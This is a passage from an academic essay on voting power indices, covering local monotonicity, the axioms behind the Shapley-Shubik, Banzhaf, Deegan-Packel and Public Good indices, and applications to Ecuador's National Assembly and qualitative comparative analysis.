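Restricting the class creates a new difficulty, because splitting a plurality game into parts with only one minimal winning coalition each leads outside the class. A plurality contest always has a winner, but such parts usually have arrangements in which nobody wins. *Power in plurality games* (van den Brink, Dimitrov and Rusinowska, 2024) studies games in which every arrangement has at least one winner, and characterises a different index with five new axioms. The index gives equal weight to every arrangement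 of the voters, divides this weight equally among the arrangement's winning coalitions, and divides each coalition's part equally among its members. For Andalusia's five parties, which have 52 possible arrangements, the index gives PSOE 0.456, PP 0.154, Podemos 0.148, Ciudadanos 0.129 and IU 0.113.

Most of the five axioms describe what happens when one more coalition wins in an arrangement that already has a winner. In the Andalusian game, every arrangement has exactly one winner, so adding another produces a game outside the class with this property. Van den Brink and colleagues leave open how to characterise indices for games in this class, and suggest axioms in which one winning coalition replaces another.

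## Local monotonicity, a property outside the axiom sets

Once a set of axioms singles out an index, it settles everything that is true of that index, including properties that no axiom in the set mentions. Replacing one axiom can therefore change many properties at once. The most disputed of these is local monotonicity, which requires that a voter with more weight never gets a smaller number than a voter with less:

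$$w_i \ge w_j \implies f_i(v) \ge f_j(v) \quad \text{in every weighted majority game } v.$$

None of the three classic axiom sets includes local monotonicity. The Shapley-Shubik index satisfies it, but the Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices violate it. Adding it to Dubey's axioms would therefore be redundant, and if it were added to either of the other two sets, no index would satisfy all the axioms.

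Holler and Napel (2003) point out in *Local Monotonicity of Power* that most axiom sets for power indices differ in only one axiom, and conclude that the variety of indices must come from "hard-to-fathom combinations" of axioms. For local monotonicity, however, one can see what the distinguishing axiom does.

### From transfer to local monotonicity

Let voter $i$ have at least as much weight as voter $j$, and let $S$ be a swing for $j$. If $S$ doesn't contain $i$, it is also a swing for $i$, because $i$ brings at least as many votes as $j$. If $S$ contains $i$, replacing $i$ with $j$ gives a coalition that is no heavier than $S$, so it loses, and it wins when $i$ joins. Each swing for $j$ thus corresponds to a different swing for $i$ of the same size.

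Any index that adds up swings, with non-negative weights that depend only on coalition size, is therefore locally monotonic. Einy and Haimanko proved that an index satisfying transfer, anonymity and the null player property must add up swings in this way. Efficiency then makes the weights positive. The original Banzhaf index is locally monotonic for the same reason, and normalising it doesn't change how it ranks the voters.

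### A voter with more votes and less power

In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] the Public Good index gives voter 2 the same value as voters 3 and 4, which local monotonicity allows. Holler and Napel's example of a violation is the five-voter game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. Its minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}.

| Index | Voter 1 (35 votes) | Voter 2 (20 votes) | Voters 3, 4 and 5 (15 votes each) |
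|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 0.440 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Public Good | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Colomer-Martínez | 0.450 | 0.134 | 0.138 |
| Holler-Colomer-Martínez | 0.444 | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Voter 2 does worse because its extra votes make partners redundant. Voters 1 and 2 can win by themselves, so they form only one minimal winning coalition together. Voters 1 and 3 need one of the two other small voters, so they share two minimal winning coalitions. Voter 2 is also critical in {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}, but these are not minimal. Altogether, voter 2 is critical in five winning coalitions, two of them minimal, and voter 3 is critical in three, all minimal.

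In the unanimity games of the five minimal winning coalitions, voter 2's values sum to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and voter 3's to 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 11/12. DP-mergeability divides both sums by 5, so voter 3 stays ahead. Transfer corrects for the overlaps between the coalitions by subtracting 11/20 from voter 2's sum and 4/5 from voter 3's, which leaves voter 2 ahead with 1/5 to 7/60. PG-mergeability widens voter 3's lead because it gives the smallest coalition, {1, 2}, the least weight.

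Replacing symmetry with weighted symmetry doesn't remove the reversal, as the last two rows of the table show.

No other fixed set of weights for coalition sizes guarantees local monotonicity either. Freixas and Pons's index, with $h(S) = 1/|S|$, ranks voter 2 above voter 3 in this game. But in the game [2; 2, 1, ..., 1] with $n$ voters, voter 1 can act alone and any two others can act together. If coalitions with one and two members have weights $h_1$ and $h_2$, voter 1's share is proportional to $h_1$ and each other voter's to $(n-2)h_2/2$. Each small voter's share exceeds voter 1's once $n$ is large enough, which for Freixas and Pons's index means seven voters or more.

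### The case for a requirement

Felsenthal and Machover (1995), in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, proposed several postulates that any reasonable index ought to satisfy. In their book of 1998 they called an index that violates local monotonicity "pathological". Braham and Steffen (2002), in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, lay out the argument behind this verdict, which has four steps:

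1. Voter $i$ dominates voter $j$ if $i$ can take $j$'s place in any winning coalition without making it lose.
2. In a weighted majority game, a voter dominates everyone who has the same weight or less.
3. A voter who dominates another can contribute whatever the other can to any coalition, and possibly more.
4. Such a voter therefore has at least as much power, and an index that gives the voter a smaller number doesn't measure power.

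The first step is a definition, and the second follows from adding up votes. Only the move from the third step to the fourth is contentious. Felsenthal and Machover thought the case for it so strong that it "hardly needs spelling out". Gambarelli and Freixas (1997) instead started from properties that the best-known indices share and used dominance to identify the reasonable indices. This is weaker support, because the shared properties depend on which indices one counts as well known.

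Two of Felsenthal and Machover's other postulates concern changes in the committee. The first, which they call the transfer postulate, requires that a voter not gain power by giving votes to another voter. It is unrelated to Dubey's axiom of the same name. The second requires that a voter who absorbs another end up with more power than before, unless the absorbed voter was a null player. *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures* (Holler and Napel, 2004) reports that the Shapley-Shubik and original Banzhaf indices satisfy both postulates, as well as dominance and local monotonicity. The normalised Banzhaf index fails the two postulates about changes, and the Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices fail all four.

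In the five-voter game, voter 2 can lose votes and score higher on some indices. If voter 2 gives five votes to voter 1, the game becomes [51; 40, 15, 15, 15, 15], and voter 2's Public Good index rises from 2/15 to 1/6. If voter 2 discards the five votes instead, the game becomes [51; 35, 15, 15, 15, 15]. Its Public Good index is then 2/11 and its Deegan-Packel index is 0.179, both higher than in the original game, while its Shapley-Shubik index falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

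This seems to me the best argument for the requirement, because anyone with 20 votes can choose to cast only 15. Holler and Napel call such reasoning misleading, since none of the established indices assumes that voters rationally pursue particular preferences. They are right that an index need not predict what voter 2 would do, but the argument is about what voter 2 can do, which requires no assumption about preferences. A better objection is that a party with 20 disciplined seats may be unable to commit itself to using only 15.

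### A property of some games

Holler and Napel treat local monotonicity as a property that the distribution of power has in some games and lacks in others. They argue that an index that can never show a reversal cannot be used to alert a disadvantaged voter or to design a voting rule without reversals. They also ask why anyone who insists on following the order of the weights doesn't just use the weights. The answer is that local monotonicity only forbids reversals, so an index can satisfy it and still give equal power to parties with 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes.

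Felsenthal and Machover also note that no established index guarantees that a voter who loses votes loses power. When [70; 55, 35, 10] becomes [70; 50, 25, 25], voter 1 loses five votes, yet its Shapley-Shubik index rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But voter 2 has lost ten votes and can no longer block proposals on its own. Felsenthal and Machover can accept this result and still reject an index that gives a voter less power than another voter with fewer votes in the same game, because the rest of the committee is then the same for both.

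Reversals are easier to defend when something besides the votes matters. Napel, Nohn and Alonso-Meijide (2012), in *Monotonicity of Power in Weighted Voting Games with Restricted Communication*, consider committees in which only voters linked by a communication channel can cooperate. Suppose that in the council with 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes, the two larger members can communicate only through the smallest. No coalition can then form without the smallest member, whose Shapley-Shubik index in the resulting game is 2/3. Strategic bargaining can also produce reversals. Montero (2014), in *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting*, shows that the equilibrium of a standard legislative bargaining model violates dominance.

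Holler and Napel conclude that discarding an index because of a reversal means rejecting its assumptions about the decision and the voters' behaviour. They are right, but this gives no reason to accept those assumptions. The Public Good index uses no information about communication or bargaining, so its reversal in the five-voter game cannot be evidence of either. Kurz partly accepts that the violation is a feature of the index, but has seen no convincing explanation of what the violation indicates.

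One candidate is a decomposition by Mika Widgrén, which Holler and Napel report. It splits the normalised Banzhaf index into the Public Good index and a remainder from coalitions that are not minimal. In the five-voter game, 15 of the 25 critical positions are in minimal winning coalitions. Voter 2 has three of the other ten and voter 3 has none, so

$$\text{voter 2:}\quad \tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac{2}{15} + \tfrac25 \cdot \tfrac{3}{10} = \tfrac15, \qquad \text{voter 3:}\quad \tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac{3}{15} + \tfrac25 \cdot 0 = \tfrac{3}{25}.$$

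Widgrén interprets the remainder as a kind of luck, because coalitions with superfluous members form only by accident when the outcome is a public good. On this interpretation, the Public Good index reflects the fact that voter 2's advantage lies entirely in such coalitions. The coalition {1, 2, 3} may well form by luck, but once it has formed, voter 2 can defeat the proposal by leaving and voter 3 cannot. It is hard to see why that difference is also luck.

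*A Critical Reappraisal of Some Voting Power Paradoxes* casts serious doubt on how well most monotonicity postulates distinguish between measures. Measures of success (being on the winning side) pass the same tests as measures of decisiveness, so passing doesn't show that an index measures power. This overlap is expected when voters decide by coin toss, because the chance of success then ranks them in the same order as the Banzhaf index.

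### Are votes the only resource?

Braham and Steffen think both sides mistakenly treat voting weight as a voter's only resource. Their main example is a bank that grants large loans by a vote of lending staff and risk managers. The two groups have opposite tasks, so their votes are correlated whoever holds the posts.

Suppose five officials have one vote each and decide by simple majority. Three of them vote yes with probability $t$ and two with probability $1-t$, where $t$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each of the three is then decisive with probability 8/15, and each of the two with probability 3/10. All five have the same weight, so local monotonicity would require these probabilities to be equal. Braham and Steffen regard the calculation as no less a priori than the Banzhaf index, because it uses facts about the positions but not about the people who hold them.

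They keep the intuition that more resources never mean less power, but count a voter's place in the organisation as a resource. Local monotonicity in voting weight then holds only if weight is the only resource. They leave open whether the Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices meet this broader principle, because nobody has yet identified and measured the additional resources that would explain why a voter with more weight sometimes has less power. They admit that the principle might seem empty, since one can always postulate another resource, but value it because it prompts people to look for an explanation.

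The explanation is obvious for the bank but not for [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. Voter 2 can replace voter 3 in every winning coalition, and nothing in the voting rule suggests that voter 3 has anything voter 2 lacks.

### Kurz's criteria for applications

Kurz doubts that choosing an index should start from characterisations. He thinks most of them contain one axiom that is less convincing than the others and seems designed to make the theorem work. He would rather start from what an application requires, and he leaves local monotonicity off his short list of properties that nearly every application needs.

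He argues that if efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and local monotonicity were enough to make an index reasonable, the indices that average over all possible weights for a game would be reasonable too, although hardly anyone uses them. Either those indices deserve more attention or the list of properties is missing something essential. He also sees little reason to restrict local monotonicity to weighted majority games, since dominance can rank some voters in other simple games as well. These points show that local monotonicity is not sufficient, but not that an index can do without it.

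His suggestion to compare qualitative behaviour that one might observe in practice is more useful for someone choosing an index. One of his examples is the power of a dominant shareholder. Under the Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices, a voter who is not a dictator never has more than 1/2 of the power, while the Shapley-Shubik index has no such limit. The limit holds because if the voter can win alone, at least one other minimal winning coalition exists and excludes the voter. If the voter cannot win alone, each of the voter's minimal winning coalitions has at least one other member.

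Suppose one shareholder has 50 votes, fifty others have one vote each, and the quota is 51. The large shareholder needs any one partner to win, and has 50/51 of the power under the Shapley-Shubik index but only 1/2 under the other two. None of the three axiom sets includes this limit of 1/2 either, and people who know such companies may find it easier to judge than a rule for merging games.

### What it costs to enforce the property

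Freixas and Kurz (2014), in *The Cost of Getting Local Monotonicity*, calculated how far one must move from the Public Good index towards the Banzhaf index to remove all reversals. They gave each voter the score

$$\alpha\,|\eta_i(v)| + (1-\alpha)\,|M_i(v)|,$$

a mixture of the voter's number of swings and number of minimal winning coalitions. The cost is the smallest $\alpha$ from which all mixtures are locally monotonic in every weighted majority game with $n$ voters.

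The game [2; 2, 1, ..., 1] gives a lower bound. Voter 1 has $n$ swings but only one minimal winning coalition, while each other voter has $n-2$ of both. Voter 1 stays level or ahead only if

$$\alpha n + (1-\alpha) \ge n-2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \alpha \ge \frac{n-3}{n-1}.$$

Freixas and Kurz used integer linear programming to find out whether other games are worse. There are 993,061,482 weighted majority games with nine voters, even when games that differ only in the voters' names are counted once, which is too many to check individually. They described a game by one yes-or-no variable per coalition and searched for the largest reversal. Whenever they found one, they raised $\alpha$ just enough to remove it and searched again. The bound is exact for up to ten voters, and they conjecture that it always is.

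They did the same for games in which two disjoint coalitions cannot both win, and for mixtures of the Johnston and Deegan-Packel scores.

| Voters | Weight on Banzhaf, all games | Weight on Banzhaf, no two disjoint coalitions win | Weight on Johnston, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 7 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 7/9 | 3/4 | at least 1/2 |

All three columns tend to 1 as committees grow, so no fixed mixture works for every size. Holler and Napel's game is a worst case for five voters. Voter 2 has five swings and two minimal winning coalitions, and voter 3 has three of each, so local monotonicity requires $\alpha \ge 1/3$, which matches the five-voter entry in the third column.

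The figures depend on mixing raw counts. Mixing the normalised indices instead would require a weight of 5/11 on Banzhaf in this game, because the game has more swings than memberships in minimal winning coalitions.

Enforcing local monotonicity also means giving up some axioms. With $\alpha = 1/3$, dividing the scores by their total gives 19/55 to voter 1 and 9/55 to each of the others. The resulting index satisfies the three shared axioms but differs from all three classic indices, so by their uniqueness theorems it violates transfer and both mergeability axioms.

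Local monotonicity holds in games whose minimal winning coalitions all have the same size. If a heavier voter replaces a lighter one in such a coalition, every other member is still needed, because otherwise a smaller coalition would win. Only 20,079 of the weighted majority games with nine voters, about 0.002 per cent, are of this kind.

### The premise in dispute

The disagreement is about whether a coalition should still count when a heavier voter replaces a lighter one and thereby makes a third member superfluous. For example, replacing voter 3 with voter 2 in {1, 3, 4} gives the winning coalition {1, 2, 4}, in which voter 2 is critical but voter 4 is not. If every coalition in which a voter is critical counts, and coalitions of the same size count equally, local monotonicity follows from the swing argument. If coalitions with a superfluous member are excluded, {1, 2, 4} does not count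 toward voter 2's power, and it no longer follows that a voter who can do at least as much as another has at least as much power.

Someone who accepts that only minimal winning coalitions matter will therefore not abandon that view merely because local monotonicity fails, but the violation makes the view's consequences easier to judge. The view is hard to defend if power means influence over whether proposals pass, because {1, 2, 4} loses when voter 2 leaves, whether or not voter 4 was needed. If power instead means a share of a prize, whether the view is defensible depends on whether voters 1 and 2 would exclude voter 4, which the voting rule alone does not determine.

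## Using the axioms to choose an index

An axiom helps someone choose an index only if the application gives a reason to accept or reject that axiom. Kurz describes the basic procedure, which is to list the axioms that the application requires and discard every index that violates any of them. Researchers have used this procedure to choose a rule for allocating cartel damages. Machover adds in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* that the list must start from an informal idea of what power means in the case at hand. Axioms connect this idea to a formula but cannot replace it, and the resulting numbers must also make sense as measurements of that kind of power.

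The main differences between the indices come down to a few facts about the committee.

| Situation | Axioms that fit it | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Members influence whether proposals pass, and there is no prize to divide | Transfer, with the Banzhaf total or 2-efficiency instead of efficiency | Banzhaf |
| The winners divide a fixed prize, and any winning coalition may form | Efficiency and transfer | Shapley-Shubik |
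| The winners divide a fixed prize equally, and only minimal winning coalitions form | Efficiency and DP-mergeability | Deegan-Packel |
| Each winner enjoys the whole benefit, and only minimal winning coalitions form | Efficiency and PG-mergeability | Public Good |
| The winners divide a fixed prize by voting weight, and only minimal winning coalitions form | Weighted symmetry instead of symmetry | Colomer-Martínez |

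Every row of this table is open to objections, and some are serious.

### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish I-power (influence over whether proposals pass) from P-power (an expected share of a fixed prize). The sociologist James Coleman drew the same distinction in different words in 1971, when he criticised the Shapley-Shubik index. He argued that a collective decision usually has consequences of its own, which the winners cannot divide among themselves. Shapley had written that in voting games "the acquisition of power is the payoff", and one of his two examples was the UN Security Council. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the Council's decisions can benefit or harm all its members, and many others, however they voted.

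Some features of a committee rule out P-power. If the ballot is secret, nobody can tell who has earned a share of the prize, so members cannot make binding agreements about it. If two separate groups can both win, as when a minority in parliament can set up an inquiry, it is unclear who should get the prize. I-power requires neither open voting nor bargaining, and members can vote on the merits of each proposal without coordinating.

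Whether efficiency is appropriate depends on whether power means a share of a prize or influence over the outcome. The voting rule doesn't determine the size of the prize, only the members' shares, which sum to 1. But the amount of influence depends on the rule itself, as Machover points out, so the total can be larger under majority rule than under unanimity. An efficient index can't show this difference because its values sum to 1 under every rule.

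Normalising the Banzhaf index can even reverse a comparison. In an example from Felsenthal and Machover, three voters must all agree to pass a proposal and a fourth has no say. The first voter has a Banzhaf index of 1/4 and a normalised index of 1/3. If the fourth voter then gets an equal vote and any three votes are enough, the first voter's Banzhaf index rises to 3/8 but the normalised index falls to 1/4. The first voter now has more influence but a smaller share of the total. Felsenthal and Machover admit that they once treated such shares as if the total were fixed.

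A member does not always want more influence. One who expects the others to be hostile will prefer unanimity, which Machover calls "the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome". Even someone interested only in influence may need to distinguish between stopping proposals and getting them passed. Coleman measured a voter's power to prevent action by the probability that the voter is decisive when the proposal passes, and the power to initiate action by the same probability when it fails. If everyone tosses a coin in the four-voter game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], five of the 16 possible combinations of votes pass the proposal. Voter 1 is decisive in all five, and in five of the eleven that fail, so voter 1's power is 1 to prevent action and 5/11 to initiate it. For voter 2 the figures are 3/5 and 3/11. Each voter's Banzhaf index, 5/8 for voter 1 and 3/8 for voter 2, is the harmonic mean of that voter's two figures.

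The weak point of the Banzhaf index is its assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. Penrose defended it by arguing that a representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it seems to the voter. The assumption matters in practice, as in Napel's example of an assembly where each country's delegate votes as the majority of its citizens would. If all citizens toss independent coins, one citizen's chance of deciding a country's majority is inversely proportional to the square root of its population. For all citizens to have equal influence, the delegates' Banzhaf indices must then be proportional to the square roots of the populations, so a country with four times as many people should have twice the power.

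Suppose instead that all citizens of a country vote yes with the same probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each country. One citizen's chance of deciding the national majority is then inversely proportional to the population itself, so the larger country should have four times the power. Which rule is fairer depends on how similarly citizens of the same country vote, and we cannot determine that from axioms about voting rules.

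The Shapley-Shubik index has a different weakness as a measure of P-power. A voter's expected share of a prize depends on how the voters bargain, and Machover finds no convincing model of bargaining for simple games with more than two voters. The index is therefore supported only by Shapley's axioms, and he considers that support vulnerable. The index can also be derived as a measure of influence by assuming that all voters share the same random probability of voting yes. Machover objects that this treats the voters as clones and that the result no longer describes the voting rule alone.

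### When only minimal winning coalitions form

The mergeability axioms suit committees in which coalitions exclude partners they do not need. Machover finds such exclusion plausible at first sight when there is a prize to divide, because members would rather not share it with a freeloader. This assumes that members negotiate before voting and are sure of one another's votes. If a coalition expects absences or defections, it may keep a spare partner, and the argument for ignoring larger coalitions then no longer holds.

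Even if only minimal winning coalitions form, they need not be equally likely. One may consist of two large parties and another of many small ones, which may be much harder to negotiate. DP-mergeability gives both the same weight. The family of indices by Packel and Deegan allows other probabilities, but its users must get them from another source.

### Private goods and public goods

Armijos-Toro and colleagues report that Holler and Packel argued that the Deegan-Packel index suits private goods, such as a sum of money, and the Public Good index suits public goods.

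Machover thinks the account behind the Public Good index contradicts itself. It assumes that forming a coalition costs nothing and that one member's enjoyment of the good takes nothing from another's. It also assumes that only members of a minimal winning coalition may enjoy the good, to prevent free-riding. But if sharing the good takes nothing from the members, a free-rider harms nobody, and they have no reason to exclude anyone. They also have nothing to bargain about, so each would vote for or against the proposal on its merits, a situation that calls for an index of influence.

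He gives an example in which it is not even clear who benefits. In [4; 3, 2, 1, 1], voters 1, 2 and 3 may all vote yes. This coalition contains two minimal winning coalitions, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and nothing determines whether voter 2 or voter 3 should be left out. Assuming that coalitions take effort to form would explain why they stay small. However, large coalitions would then presumably take more effort than small ones, which would make it harder to defend the assumption that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely.

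The public-good account also fits the axioms less neatly than the table suggests. Suppose that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely and that each member of the one that forms enjoys a benefit worth 1. Voter $i$'s expected benefit is then

$$\frac{|M_i(v)|}{m(v)},$$

where $m(v)$ is again the number of minimal winning coalitions. In the game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] this gives (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which sums to 5/2, the average size of the two coalitions. The rule satisfies symmetry, the null player property and DP-mergeability, and violates only efficiency. Taken literally, then, a change from private to public goods changes the total and leaves the merging axiom alone. PG-mergeability becomes necessary only when someone divides the benefits by their sum, and a benefit that everyone enjoys in full gives no reason to do that.

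### Laruelle's three comparisons

Laruelle (1999), in *On the Choice of a Power Index*, compares the Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf, Johnston, Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices in three ways. She first asks which properties an index should satisfy. She then interprets a voter's power as the probability that a proposal needs that voter's support to pass, and derives this probability from assumptions about either which coalitions form or how individuals vote. Finally, she defines power as the probability of playing a crucial role, and obtains some of the indices by assessing that probability in different ways.

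Assumptions about how individual members vote and assumptions about which coalitions form can lead to the same index. The Banzhaf index follows if each member votes by an independent coin toss, or if all coalitions are equally likely. The Shapley-Shubik index follows if members share a random probability of voting yes, or if all coalition sizes are equally likely and so are all coalitions of the same size. This is useful because people may know something about how parties form coalitions but little about how individual members vote, or the reverse.

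Laruelle uses actual decision-making processes to illustrate the choice of an index, so her choice depends on the process. Her first comparison is probably the least decisive, because she and Valenciano later raised doubts about such properties in *A Critical Reappraisal of Some Voting Power Paradoxes*.

### Ecuador's National Assembly in 2021

Armijos-Toro and colleagues apply five indices to the National Assembly of Ecuador, which has 137 members. In May 2021 its benches, the official groupings of members, were UNES with 49 seats, MUPP with 27, ID and PSC with 18 each, the president's party CREO with 12, and a group of ten small parties (IND) with 13. Ecuadorian law defines a majority as half the members plus one, rounded up, so the quota is 70.

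The winning coalitions are the same as in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], so the Assembly is the familiar four-voter game with two more small voters. UNES can win with MUPP or with any two of the four smaller benches, and MUPP can win without UNES if it has any three of them, so there are 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 minimal winning coalitions. The four smaller benches are interchangeable, so the three shared axioms require only that these benches have equal index values and that all six values sum to 1.

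To see what each fourth axiom does, start with the sums of the benches' values in the 11 unanimity games.

| | UNES | MUPP | Each smaller bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the 11 unanimity games | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| DP-mergeability: divide by 11 | 0.227 | 0.136 | 0.159 |
| PG-mergeability: weight by coalition size | 0.194 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| Transfer: correct for overlaps | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

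MUPP ranks below the smaller benches in the first row. DP-mergeability divides all the sums by the same number, so the order stays the same. MUPP also ranks lower under PG-mergeability, because it belongs to five minimal winning coalitions and each smaller bench belongs to six. Transfer subtracts a net 2.1 from UNES, 1.3 from MUPP and 1.65 from each smaller bench, which puts MUPP above the smaller benches. The subtraction accounts for larger coalitions. MUPP is critical in ten winning coalitions, including five that are not minimal, while each smaller bench is critical only in its six minimal ones.

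To accept the Deegan-Packel values, one must believe that UNES and MUPP are no more likely to form a coalition than MUPP, ID, CREO and IND. The pair needs one agreement and has six seats to spare, while the larger coalition must unite four benches, one of them comprising ten parties, and has exactly the 70 seats needed. One must also believe that UNES and MUPP would share the prize equally. The Public Good index gives the four-bench coalition twice the weight of the pair, which is reasonable only if a benefit counts once for each bench that enjoys it. To accept the Shapley-Shubik values, one needs no view about which coalitions are minimal, but one needs either a reason to divide a fixed total according to Shapley's axioms or a belief that the benches' votes are correlated in the way described above.

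These commitments are easier to judge if we suppose that a proposal also needed the support of at least three benches. This would stop only the coalition of UNES and MUPP.

| Index | UNES | MUPP | Each smaller bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.400 → 0.367 | 0.200 → 0.167 | 0.100 → 0.117 |
| Banzhaf | 0.688 → 0.656 | 0.313 → 0.281 | 0.188 → 0.219 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.227 → 0.238 | 0.136 → 0.167 | 0.159 → 0.149 |
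| Public Good | 0.194 → 0.217 | 0.139 → 0.174 | 0.167 → 0.152 |

Under the last two indices, UNES and MUPP would both gain power if they could no longer pass laws together. They could still win with any one of the smaller benches, so four new minimal winning coalitions would replace the old one. UNES and MUPP would then be together in four of 14 coalitions instead of one of 11. Someone who believes that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely must accept this result. It is more natural to conclude that a coalition of just UNES and MUPP had a better than one in 11 chance to begin with.

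Political knowledge also counts against treating all minimal winning coalitions as equally likely. Armijos-Toro and colleagues consider coalitions of CREO and UNES practically impossible because of their opposing ideas. If we exclude the three minimal winning coalitions that contain both and treat the other eight as equally likely, the Deegan-Packel formula gives UNES and MUPP 0.188 each, ID, PSC and IND 0.177 each, and CREO 0.094. MUPP no longer scores below the smaller groups. But these values violate symmetry, because CREO and ID are interchangeable under the voting rule and yet receive different values. They describe the politics of one parliament, which is a legitimate subject but a different one from power under the voting rule alone.

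In June 2021, CREO and some members from other parties formed a new bench, BAN, with 25 seats. UNES now had 48, MUPP 25, ID 16, PSC 14 and the independents 9. There were eight minimal winning coalitions. UNES could win with MUPP, with BAN, or with any two of the three smallest benches. MUPP and BAN could also win together with any two of those three.

| Index | UNES | MUPP | CREO, then BAN | ID, PSC and IND, each |
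|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.400 → 0.467 | 0.200 → 0.167 | 0.100 → 0.167 | 0.100 → 0.067 |
| Banzhaf | 0.688 → 0.750 | 0.313 → 0.250 | 0.188 → 0.250 | 0.188 → 0.125 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.227 → 0.250 | 0.136 → 0.156 | 0.159 → 0.156 | 0.159 → 0.146 |
| Public Good | 0.194 → 0.200 | 0.139 → 0.160 | 0.167 → 0.160 | 0.167 → 0.160 |

The president's side more than doubled its seats, but only its Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices rise, while the other two fall slightly. The Public Good index falls because BAN belongs to fewer minimal winning coalitions than CREO did, four out of eight compared with six out of eleven. Armijos-Toro and colleagues find the fall surprising because they mistakenly write that BAN belongs to more. BAN does depend less on UNES than CREO did, since UNES was in half of CREO's minimal winning coalitions but is in only one of BAN's four.

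Armijos-Toro and colleagues want to explain why the government had to work so hard to get its laws through the Assembly. That is a question about influence, so the Banzhaf index is the natural choice, although they do not calculate it. If the other benches vote independently and at random, the president's bench decides the outcome in 3/16 of votes in May and in 1/4 from June. An index of P-power would better suit a study of how benches share out paid posts.

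Members continued to change benches until December, when BAN had 28 seats, but the minimal winning coalitions stayed the same. The Shapley-Shubik, Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices therefore did not change, while BAN's weight-based Holler-Colomer-Martínez index rose from 0.168 to 0.188. BAN was no more able to pass laws in December than in June, so anyone who prefers the weight-based index as a measure of influence must explain what else BAN had gained.

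### Explaining outcomes in qualitative comparative analysis

Power indices can also measure how much a single factor contributes to an outcome. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a social science method, looks for combinations of conditions that are sufficient for an outcome. Damonte compares these combinations to recipes, in which the outcome occurs when all the right conditions are present. A condition may matter only in combination with others, and several combinations may lead to the same outcome (Be-cause Health training material, 2016).

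Suppose a company's foreign branch succeeds if it has either a local manager and a well-known brand, or a local manager, low costs and a partner firm. A truth table for these four conditions lists 16 combinations of present and absent conditions, five of which lead to success. With the conditions numbered 1 to 4 in the order above, these five are the winning coalitions of [5; 3, 2, 1, 1]. The two combinations in the first sentence, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, are its minimal winning coalitions.

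Haake and Schneider (2024), in *Playing games with QCA*, point out that the method has no measure of a single condition's explanatory power, and propose the normalised Banzhaf index. In the example, adding a local manager turns failure into success in five of the eight possible combinations of the other conditions, so the manager condition has a Banzhaf index of 5/8 and a normalised index of 1/2. Its Deegan-Packel index would be 5/12, because that index treats the two recipes as equally important, although the first accounts for four of the five successful rows and the second for two, with one row satisfying both. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) also starts from sets of causes that are close to minimal, and characterises a variant of the Johnston index for them.

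Haake and Schneider (2026), in *An Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Index to Measure Influence*, characterise the Banzhaf index by new axioms that they tie directly to the QCA method. They cite earlier characterisations, including those of Dubey and Shapley, Lehrer, Feltkamp, and Casajus. Those older axioms also have a meaning in a truth table.

| Axiom | Meaning for conditions in a truth table |
|---|---|
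| Null player property | A condition that never changes the outcome explains nothing |
| Symmetry | Two conditions that can replace each other in every row explain equally much |
| Transfer, restated | If one row changes from failure to success, the effect on a condition's number does not depend on the other rows |
| 2-efficiency | If two conditions become one, it explains as much as they did together |

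The first three axioms are easy to accept in this setting. Transfer is arguably more natural here than in voting, because each row is a separate finding about the world. 2-efficiency is harder to justify, because treating brand and low costs as a single condition removes every row in which a branch has one without the other, and a researcher needs those rows to separate the effects of brand and low costs.

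Efficiency has little to recommend it as a basic requirement, because there is no fixed amount of explanation to divide among the conditions. Suppose that in one study an outcome requires all three conditions, and in another any two are enough. The Banzhaf index is the share of possible contexts in which a condition makes a difference, which is 1/4 in the first study and 1/2 in the second. The normalised index is 1/3 in both. Normalising does no harm if a researcher only wants to compare conditions within one study.

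Haake and Schneider also show that the Banzhaf index in their model is an average of Shapley-Shubik indices. The original index is still not efficient, since the Banzhaf values in the example sum to 5/4. Averaging the Shapley-Shubik indices of the same simple games for every condition would always give a total of 1, so the average must work differently for the original index.

The main objection to using the index in QCA is that it gives every row of the truth table the same weight. In voting, one can defend equal weights as a way of ignoring everything except the rule, but in QCA the data show which combinations are common, rare or never occur. If no branch in the data has a local manager, low costs and a partner but no well-known brand, the researcher must guess what would happen in that row. Changing the guess from success to failure changes the Banzhaf values from (5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8)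 to (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). Rows with data can be doubtful too, because real cases often fit such all-or-nothing relationships only approximately (De Souter 2024, *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*).

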